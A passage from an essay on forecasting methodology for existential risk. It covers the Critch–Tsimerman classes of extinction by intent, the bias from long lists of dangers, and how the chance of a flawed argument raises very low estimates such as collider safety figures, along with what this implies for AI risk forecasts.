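The best a forecaster can do is state the probability of unlisted routes separately. Suppose the listed routes come to 4% and the forecaster adds 1% for unlisted ones, for a total of 5%. A reader who disagrees with the 1% can change it and keep the 4%. If the forecaster adds 10% instead, the reader can see that most of the 14% total comes from unlisted routes, which the total alone would not show.

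A list can cover every case if it sorts cases by a question that always has an answer. Critch and Tsimerman do this with five classes, which depend on who, if anyone, intended to kill. No case belongs to two classes, so the five probabilities would add up exactly to the total. This is an advantage over a list of routes such as war and famine, which overlap.

But the scheme doesn't show how likely any of its five classes is. Wars can be sorted into those that begin on a Tuesday and those that don't, but this doesn't show how likely a war is. The five classes also need not carry equal risk. Splitting "an individual or small group" into two classes would leave the risk unchanged, though experiments on unpacking suggest that people's estimates might rise. To estimate the probability of any class, a forecaster needs evidence about motives, abilities and safeguards, which the trials and surveys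 examine.

The unlisted routes remain within the classes, since a class such as "intended by an AI" includes every method an AI might use, known or unknown. The scheme is complete only for events that kill all or almost all people. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which would be slower.

Estimating risk from a long list of dangers can make the total too high, just as splitting one danger into many stages can make it too low. Someone who gives each of 30 independent dangers a 2% chance, because any lower number feels uncomfortable, will conclude that there is a 45% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each were one in 10,000, the total would be 0.3%. Yudkowsky complained of the same reluctance to use extreme numbers, but here it favors the people who expect disaster.

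### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All these sums assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens to a very small estimate when someone drops that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. A reader might think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, which should be about 1,000 times higher than the report's.

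An error rate of one in 1,000 is a generous estimate of scientific reliability. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter at three levels. A calculation can be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. A model can leave something out, as in a 1954 American nuclear test that was about two to four times as powerful as its designers had predicted. The underlying theory can also be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity helps to heat it.

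Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential study put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The researchers' corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument does not mean that its conclusion is false.

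*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a much bolder claim by a physicist, who mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about black holes at a later collider. The calculation may well be right, but nobody can be sure enough of any calculation to justify a probability that low.

Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake can generally make an estimate too high as easily as too low, but they argue that correcting an estimate of one in a billion could raise it far more than lower it. They add that independent arguments can provide reassurance even though any one of them might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

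How much of this applies to AI depends on the size of the estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. For a figure like Carlsmith's 5%, a one in 1,000 chance of error would hardly matter. But a forecast about AI is much less reliable than a collider study. If there is an even chance that a six-step argument is badly wrong, the total is 2.5% plus half of whatever the risk would be if the argument were wrong. If that risk is 1%, the total is 3%, and if it is 20%, the total is 12.5%. Doubt about the argument can therefore move a moderate estimate in either direction, so it is not by itself a reason to be more worried.

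Very low estimates are more sensitive to the chance that the calculation behind them is wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from disease by 2100 was 0.012%. If that figure had come from a calculation with a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 1%, the combined estimate would be 0.11%, about nine times higher. But the forecasters gave overall judgements, which may already allow for being wrong, so this adjustment could count the same doubt twice.

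A single error can also affect many routes at once. If the ten estimates of 0.5% all depend on one assumption about how many people would try to kill everyone, and the true number is ten times higher, each route's probability could be 5%. Even if the routes were otherwise independent, the total would then rise from 4.9% to 40%.
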